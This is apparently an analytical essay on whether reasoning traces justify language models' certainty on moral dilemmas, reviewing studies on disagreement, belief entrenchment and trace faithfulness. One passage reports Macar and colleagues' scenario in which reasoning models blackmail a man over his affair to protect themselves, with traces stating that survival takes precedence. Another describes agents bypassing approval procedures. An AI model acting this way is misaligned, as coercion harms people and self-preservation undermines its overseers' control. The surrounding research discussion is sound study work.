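On a random sample of ordinary cases, the R1 models won 40 per cent of comparisons on variance correlation, which was not a significant difference, and 62 per cent on the distributional gap. So there is no clear sign that training for long reasoning made models worse at predicting which cases would divide people. The training seems to have made them underestimate disagreement on the cases where people disagreed most. Adding "Wait" to prolong their reasoning did not reliably improve the results.

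In 95 per cent of comparisons, asking for a percentage gave a better variance correlation than counting ten answers. This does not show that repeated sampling is worse in general, because the sampled prompt asked which label most people would choose, and a model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split should give the majority label every time.

These tasks differ from moral dilemmas. Judging hate speech has a moral side, but the annotators were applying a written definition, and the other tasks are mostly not moral. The model is also predicting other people's answers, so it could correctly predict that 40 per cent of doctors would keep silent and still answer "speak" in every trace. Ni and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better calibrated. They treat calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities,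 so a model could improve at one and get worse at the other.

### Training on one correct answer

Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on problems with a single verifiable answer. They read 40 cases where R1, a reasoning model, and V3, a conventional one, were given the same instructions but made very different predictions. In 85 per cent of these cases, R1's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's reasoning took into account people from different backgrounds.

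It is easy to see why such a reward would favour convergence. If only one answer earns a point, the best policy is to give it every time. The same happens even if the reward comes from a divided public. Suppose we ask a random person whether a verdict is right, a share p of people say "permissible", and the model says "permissible" with probability q. Its expected reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

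This is a straight line in q, so whenever p is above one half, the reward is highest at q = 1. With a 65/35 public, always saying "permissible" earns 0.65 on average, while matching the public's split earns only 0.545. For 0.65 to be the best answer, the model would have to state a probability and be scored on it, for example with a penalty equal to the squared distance between that probability and each person's verdict, coded as 1 for "permissible" and 0 otherwise.

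However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Four of the five R1 models were smaller models that learned by imitating R1's output, without that reinforcement learning. Their conventional counterparts also had different training data, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, come closer to a direct test on moral questions. They trained two small models on *MOREBENCH*, with its expert-written criteria as the basis of the reward. Four of their training methods maximise the average reward. A fifth, FlowRL, aims to produce answers in proportion to an exponential function of their reward r:

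target probability of an answer ∝ e^(βr)

where β controls how strongly it favours higher scores. Two answers with equal scores should then be equally likely. A method that only maximises reward has no preference between giving one of them every time and alternating.

On the benchmark's practical dilemmas, DAPO, the best of the reward-maximising methods, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67, while FlowRL raised it to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues had expected FlowRL to do better, because many moral questions have more than one defensible answer. They conclude that training for moral reasoning does not inherently require methods that preserve diversity.

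That conclusion is much narrower than it sounds because of how the answers are rewarded and scored. The score is the average quality of a model's answers, and no answer gets credit for differing from the others. If an answer that favours speaking scores 0.70 and one that favours silence scores 0.68, a model that always advises the doctor to speak averages 0.70, while one that splits its answers evenly averages 0.69. Varied answers could help the model find better ones during training, but spreading its final answers can't raise this score.

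The criteria also reward steps such as identifying who is affected and weighing the trade-offs, which a good answer on either side will include. Zhang and colleagues mapped 500 high-scoring answers per question by the similarity of their text. In the cases they show, moral answers clustered more tightly than answers to mathematics problems. But two answers can discuss the same considerations in similar language and reach opposite verdicts, so a tight cluster needn't mean moral agreement. During training, a small model marked the answers by imitating GPT-5's marking. Its marks agreed with GPT-5's 87 per cent of the time on the practical dilemmas but only 69 per cent on questions about particular ethical theories, which adds noise to the reward.

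Their case study is the better evidence of convergence. A fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in exchange for career opportunities. Six answers, two from each of three methods including FlowRL, all recommended writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately. If this is typical, models trained with a reward that has no single correct verdict can still give very uniform advice, whatever the training method. The reward may not be the cause, since we don't know what the models would have advised before training, and most people might give the blogger the same advice.

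### Newer reasoning models

The 2026 work with newer reasoning models covers only parts of the question. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely various conclusions were, which is not a moral task. Gemini 3 wrote longer traces on items where people's judgments were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50, so trace length accounted for about a quarter of the variation in human spread. Trace length correlated less with how long people took, at most 0.25 for any model. Pooling all the models' answers brought them closer to the human distribution, but not as close as people were to each other.

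Madur remarks in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* that the scenarios that split the five models, such as the footbridge dilemma and torture to find a ticking bomb, also tend to divide human raters. That is encouraging, but Madur based it on the scenarios' reputation in moral philosophy and did not survey people about them. A simple experiment that is still missing would be to draw repeated traces from a current reasoning model on dilemmas with known human splits and compute the variance correlation for the model's own verdicts.

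Even a good result there would only concern verdicts, not the reasons behind them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators and models judged ethical cases and selected the principles behind their judgments. The leading models agreed with each other about the principles more than people agreed with each other, and much more than the models agreed with people. The overlap between people and models was lowest for duty-based principles, at 0.235 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. A model could therefore split 65 to 35 on the doctor's question, as the doctors do, because of competing considerations that few of the doctors had in mind.

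## Whether certainty gained by reasoning is justified

The model in the doctor example gives "permissible" a probability of 0.58 when it answers at once and 0.99 after a long trace. That increase may be justified. The trace might contain the argument that medical secrecy exists to protect people from harm, so it can't require a doctor to let someone else come to harm. If that argument settles the question, the model should end up more certain than it began. But the model may instead have favoured "permissible" from the start and added arguments on that side until the trace contained little else. The certainty would then have come from one-sided arguing, and a model that started at 0.42 might have ended up just as sure of the opposite verdict.

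A model's reasoning trace could contain the same sentences whether or not its certainty is justified, so reading the trace won't show which is the case. Even without an answer key, researchers can change the reasoning and see how the verdict changes.

| What the researcher does | Expected result if a consideration settled the question | Expected result if the model argued for its first leaning |
|---|---|---|
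| Compares beliefs before and after reasoning on many dilemmas | The starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the change | Beliefs move further towards the side they started on |
| Starts traces from opposite leanings | The traces end in the same verdict | The traces end further apart |
| Removes the consideration and lets the model write on | Certainty falls | Another argument replaces it and certainty stays high |
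| Gives the consideration to a copy of the model that hasn't reasoned | The copy's verdict moves | The copy's verdict hardly moves |

The four tests can show that a consideration changed the model's verdict without showing that the change was justified, so a fallacy that changed the verdict every time would pass all four.

Disagreement between traces also limits how much of the certainty can be justified. If exactly one verdict is right in the doctor example, at most 65 per cent of the traces reached it. Reading 0.99 as the chance of being right would then overstate that chance by at least 34 percentage points on average.

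This check is useless when the traces agree. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With its thinking mode on, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of sampled runs, depending on the system prompt. One trace briefly mentions where the car might be parked, then returns to comparing speed, weather and effort. This is a single question put to a small model, but it shows that a model can reason at length and still give the same wrong answer in almost every run.

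### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test of reasoning on the martingale property, by which a present belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next change:

1. Take many yes-or-no questions and record the belief in "yes" before a piece of reasoning, as a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Record the belief again afterwards, and subtract to get the change, Δb.
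3. Fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = M × b + c

The slope M is the Martingale Score. With a bar for the average over questions, the least-squares estimate is

M = Σᵢ (Δbᵢ − Δb̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)²

A positive slope means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. An invented example with four dilemmas shows the calculation for two models with the same starting beliefs.

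| Dilemma | Belief before | Model A after | Change | Model B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.04 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0 for both models. For model A, the top of the fraction is

(−0.3)(−0.10) + (−0.1)(−0.04) + (0.1)(0.04) + (0.3)(0.10) = 0.068

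and the bottom is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M is 0.34. Model B changed its beliefs by at least as much on every dilemma, but its slope is 0.

He and colleagues applied the score to six models in three domains: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments), and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They asked the models to think step by step, then had another model, GPT-4o, rate the belief after each step. On a small sample, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72.

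The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and system prompt that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.04 on forecasts, 0.09 on paper decisions and 0.10 on r/ChangeMyView, the domain closest to contested dilemmas, though many of its topics aren't moral. Each slope covers a single reasoning step, and He and colleagues note that the effect may add up over a whole trace. If each step moved a belief 10 per cent further from 0.5, a belief of 0.60 would reach 0.76 after ten steps.

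DeepSeek R1, the only model in the main comparison trained for long reasoning, was less entrenched than the others in the pooled analysis. On r/ChangeMyView with no system prompt, its slope was 0.050, against 0.116 for its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek V3. This counts against the idea that training for long reasoning must make a model more entrenched. But R1 is only one model, and GPT-4o had a lower slope than R1 on forecasts without a system prompt.

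The pooled analysis also favoured debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides. A lone trace can skip the opposing case, but in a debate one copy has to make it. The published scores are less consistent than the pooled result. Averaged over models and prompts, debate lowered the slope from 0.04 to −0.01 on forecasts and from 0.10 to 0.07 on r/ChangeMyView, but raised it to 0.14 on paper decisions. (The average of 0.09 for step-by-step reasoning on paper decisions seems to ignore the minus signs on three negative scores. With the signs, it is 0.06.)

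In another condition, the system prompt instructed models to give only arguments for their existing belief. On r/ChangeMyView, the average slope was 0.112 with this prompt, 0.100 with no system prompt, and 0.095 with a prompt that asked for critical thinking. Either the models already argue almost as one-sidedly as they can on such questions, or the score isn't sensitive enough to distinguish one-sided reasoning from ordinary reasoning. On forecasts, the one-sided prompt doubled the slope, so the score is sensitive to one-sidedness in some domains.

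### How to interpret the slope

A positive slope shows that a model's beliefs before and after reasoning are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. For example, a model's first hunches on maths problems might be right 90 per cent of the time, while it gives them a probability of only 0.6. Careful checking would then usually raise its confidence, and the slope would be positive because its initial confidence was too low.

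He and colleagues could compare the final forecasts with what happened. Set-ups with slopes further from zero had less accurate forecasts. The average squared error was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Always answering 50 per cent would give an error of 0.25. This suggests that entrenched forecasts were worse, but the evidence is a correlation across set-ups, and the forecasts were poor in all of them. The slope was largest on r/ChangeMyView, where there were no outcomes to check.

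The judge had to give its own probability as an outside observer, first before reading any reasoning and then after each step. The score therefore partly measures how far the text sways a reader, which may differ from how far it sways the model that wrote it. Random errors in the ratings would also lower the measured slope, because a belief that the judge happens to rate too high will tend to fall at the next step. The true slope could therefore be higher.

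A zero slope doesn't show that the final certainty is correct either. If a model settled every dilemma with the coin toss from the discussion of checkpoints, weighted by its starting belief, its slope would be zero, but it would always end up completely certain. A model that starts at 0.95 on a false claim and stays there shows no entrenchment, because the score measures only changes in belief.

Reasoning can change a belief predictably even when the slope is zero. If it always adds 0.10 to the belief in "permissible", the fitted line is flat and the bias appears only in the constant c, so researchers should report c as well.

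The interpretation of the slope also depends on how belief is measured. The continuation distribution always has the martingale property, so its expected slope is zero however good or bad the reasoning is. A positive slope can be informative only for other measures of belief, such as forced answers, stated confidence or a judge's rating.

### Whether the trace causes the verdict

A trace can't have justified an increase in certainty if it had no influence on the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on commonsense, legal-reasoning and science questions. Earlier work had found little benefit from reasoning on most of these question sets. The answer changed in 25 per cent of cases for conventional chat models, 24 per cent for two models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, and 65 per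 cent for three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's output.

The two reasoning models usually finished with the answer they would have given immediately. For Qwen3-32B, the probability of that answer often stayed nearly flat throughout the trace. QwQ-32B showed larger swings even when it returned to its first answer, as one would expect if it had considered alternatives. When the reasoning models did change an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to end up with the correct one. The imitating models started out much less certain, which probably explains part of their high rate of change.

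Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In some of the imitating models, traces that never mentioned the cue raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step. In the reasoning models, that probability was often high from the start, even when the trace gave the professor's opinion as a reason. Whether a trace states the real reason for an answer therefore doesn't show whether the trace influenced it. Researchers who want to know whether a moral argument influenced a model's answer need to test that directly.

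*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports traces where the reasoning clearly mattered. The researchers made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, the models often hedged or re-checked the result, but this hardly changed the answer.

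To test this further, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent. The boundary's position varied by model. It came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace for a Gemma model and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b.

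These results can't show how often reasoning merely confirms a first leaning, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was already right without reasoning or where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. On a question with two options, a model that already leans towards its final verdict starts above 0.5, so that probability can't rise by another 0.5. The filter would therefore remove the doctor trace that rose from 0.58 to 0.99. It also requires each question to have a correct answer, so applying the method to contested dilemmas would require a different filter.

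Macar and colleagues tested whether the reasons stated in a trace affect the decision. They used a scenario in which a model can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. For each sentence in a trace that led to blackmail, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it and compared the outcomes when the replacement sentence had a different meaning. If the removed idea reappeared later, they removed it again, and they counted the attempts needed to keep it out.

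Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" barely changed the decision to blackmail in any of the four reasoning models, even though such sentences look like the motive. They disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A reader who believed the stated motive would have misunderstood why the models chose blackmail. A moral principle in a trace on the doctor's question could have just as little effect on the answer, and the same procedure would show this.

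Another of their experiments suggests how a leaning could turn into certainty without any decisive argument. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved longer and longer portions of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The word "Wait" also appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

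The leaning in that experiment came from outside the model, and the questions weren't moral. But if a model's own moral leaning also works through many small choices and fewer re-checks, researchers who remove one sentence at a time from its reasoning may never find the source of its certainty.

### Moral thinking compared with text of the same length

Any text between the question and the answer might shift a model's choice. To control for this in scenarios that tempt a model to break a moral norm, Reblitz-Richardson used a non-moral task with the same 512-token limit, in which the model restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the violation by 0.35 more than restating did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and by 0.08 more for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, so the content of the text had an effect beyond that of its length. For Llama, more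 than half of the effect appeared with a limit of 64 tokens.

Some of that content was very simple. When Reblitz-Richardson added one sentence naming the norm to OLMo-3's restatement, the probability of the violation fell by 0.025, about a third of the full effect (interval 18 to 64 per cent). So a good part of the change may come from a reminder of the norm, with little weighing of considerations.

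The reasoning also moved the models towards what they had separately judged to be right. But they had reasoned before giving those judgments too, so the agreement may only show that reasoning pushes a model in the same direction whether it is acting or judging, rather than that the reasoning was sound.

A further set of 264 scenarios tested whether that direction is good. In each, the agent is required to follow a written approval procedure, but following it lets an absent third party suffer a loss. The agent can openly bypass the procedure to prevent the loss, with no personal gain, or contact the approver, which comes too late to help. GPT-OSS-20B bypassed the procedure in 54 per cent of scenarios when it answered at once and in 25 per cent after reasoning. It switched directly between following and bypassing the procedure in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following it.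 GPT-OSS-20B had no restatement task for comparison, but OLMo-3 did, and it also moved towards following the procedure. Llama moved mostly towards contacting the approver.

Reasoning moved GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3 towards following the rule about as strongly when the rule caused harm as when it prevented harm. Following a procedure can be defensible even when it does harm in a particular case, but this shift should have been weaker in the harmful cases if it depended on what the rule protects. The fact that reasoning produced the new choices is, by itself, little reason to trust them.

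The study measured the average probability of each choice, not certainty. After reasoning, Llama gave the violation an average probability of about 0.15, but it could have been completely certain for the violation in some scenarios and completely certain against it in others.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

When a model explains a decision it has already given, the explanation can't have caused the decision. Such explanations therefore provide a sample of pure justification to compare with reasoning written beforehand. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, collected both kinds on 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Another model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which appeal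 to duties, rights or fairness. The main measure was

gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

The gap between consequentialist and deontological reasons was +0.23 when models decided first and +0.05 when they reasoned first. Deontological reasons therefore made up a larger share of the reasons given before a decision than of those given after it, but consequentialist reasons still had a slight majority in both conditions.

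The decisions also changed. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. It seems odd that models chose to save more lives when their reasoning was less consequentialist. Part of the explanation is that the sorting scheme counts the principle that all lives have equal value as deontological, although that principle can also support saving more people.

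These results are some evidence against the view that models only justify a fixed verdict, since reasoning first changed what they chose. Their reasons also differed, but perhaps only because their choices did. A fairer comparison would use only the dilemmas where a model made the same choice whether it reasoned before or after choosing. If the reasons still differed, reasoning first would involve more than writing the same justification earlier.

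In Samway and colleagues' study, how often models gave a certain kind of reason was more clearly linked to their choices when the reasons came first. The researchers don't claim that the reasons caused the choices. They also compared six reasoning models with similar conventional models that they had asked to reason first. The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in all six pairs and gave more consequentialist reasons in five. The study doesn't show whether the reasoning models' certainty was better justified, because it recorded choices and types of reason, not confidence.

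### Sure what to do, unsure what is right

A model may also be justified in giving the same advice every time while it remains unsure about the ethics, because a choice can depend on the stakes as well as on credence. Suppose it has a credence of 0.55 that the doctor must prevent the harm, in which case silence would be a serious wrong, and a credence of 0.45 that secrecy should prevail, in which case speaking would be a minor one. Give the serious wrong a weight of 10 and the minor one a weight of 2. The expected wrongness of each choice is

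silence: 0.55 × 10 = 5.5

speaking: 0.45 × 2 = 0.9

Speaking comes out far ahead, and would stay ahead at any credence above one sixth that the doctor must prevent the harm. If the model is confident in these weights, it can be nearly certain that the doctor should speak even though its credences have an entropy of 0.99 bits. (Philosophers disagree about whether one can compare the seriousness of wrongs across moral views in this way.) Jill, the doctor with three drugs, can likewise be sure that she should give drug A, although she knows that one of the other two would be better for the patient.

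If a long trace ends in this kind of reasoning, a probability of 0.99 for "the doctor should speak" may be reasonable, but it does not mean 99 per cent confidence that secrecy matters less than preventing harm. Researchers could ask the model separately what the doctor should do given the doubt and how likely it is that secrecy should prevail. They could then make the harm less serious in small steps. In the calculation above, the advice changes once the weight of staying silent falls below about 1.6, even if the credences stay at 0.55 and 0.45.
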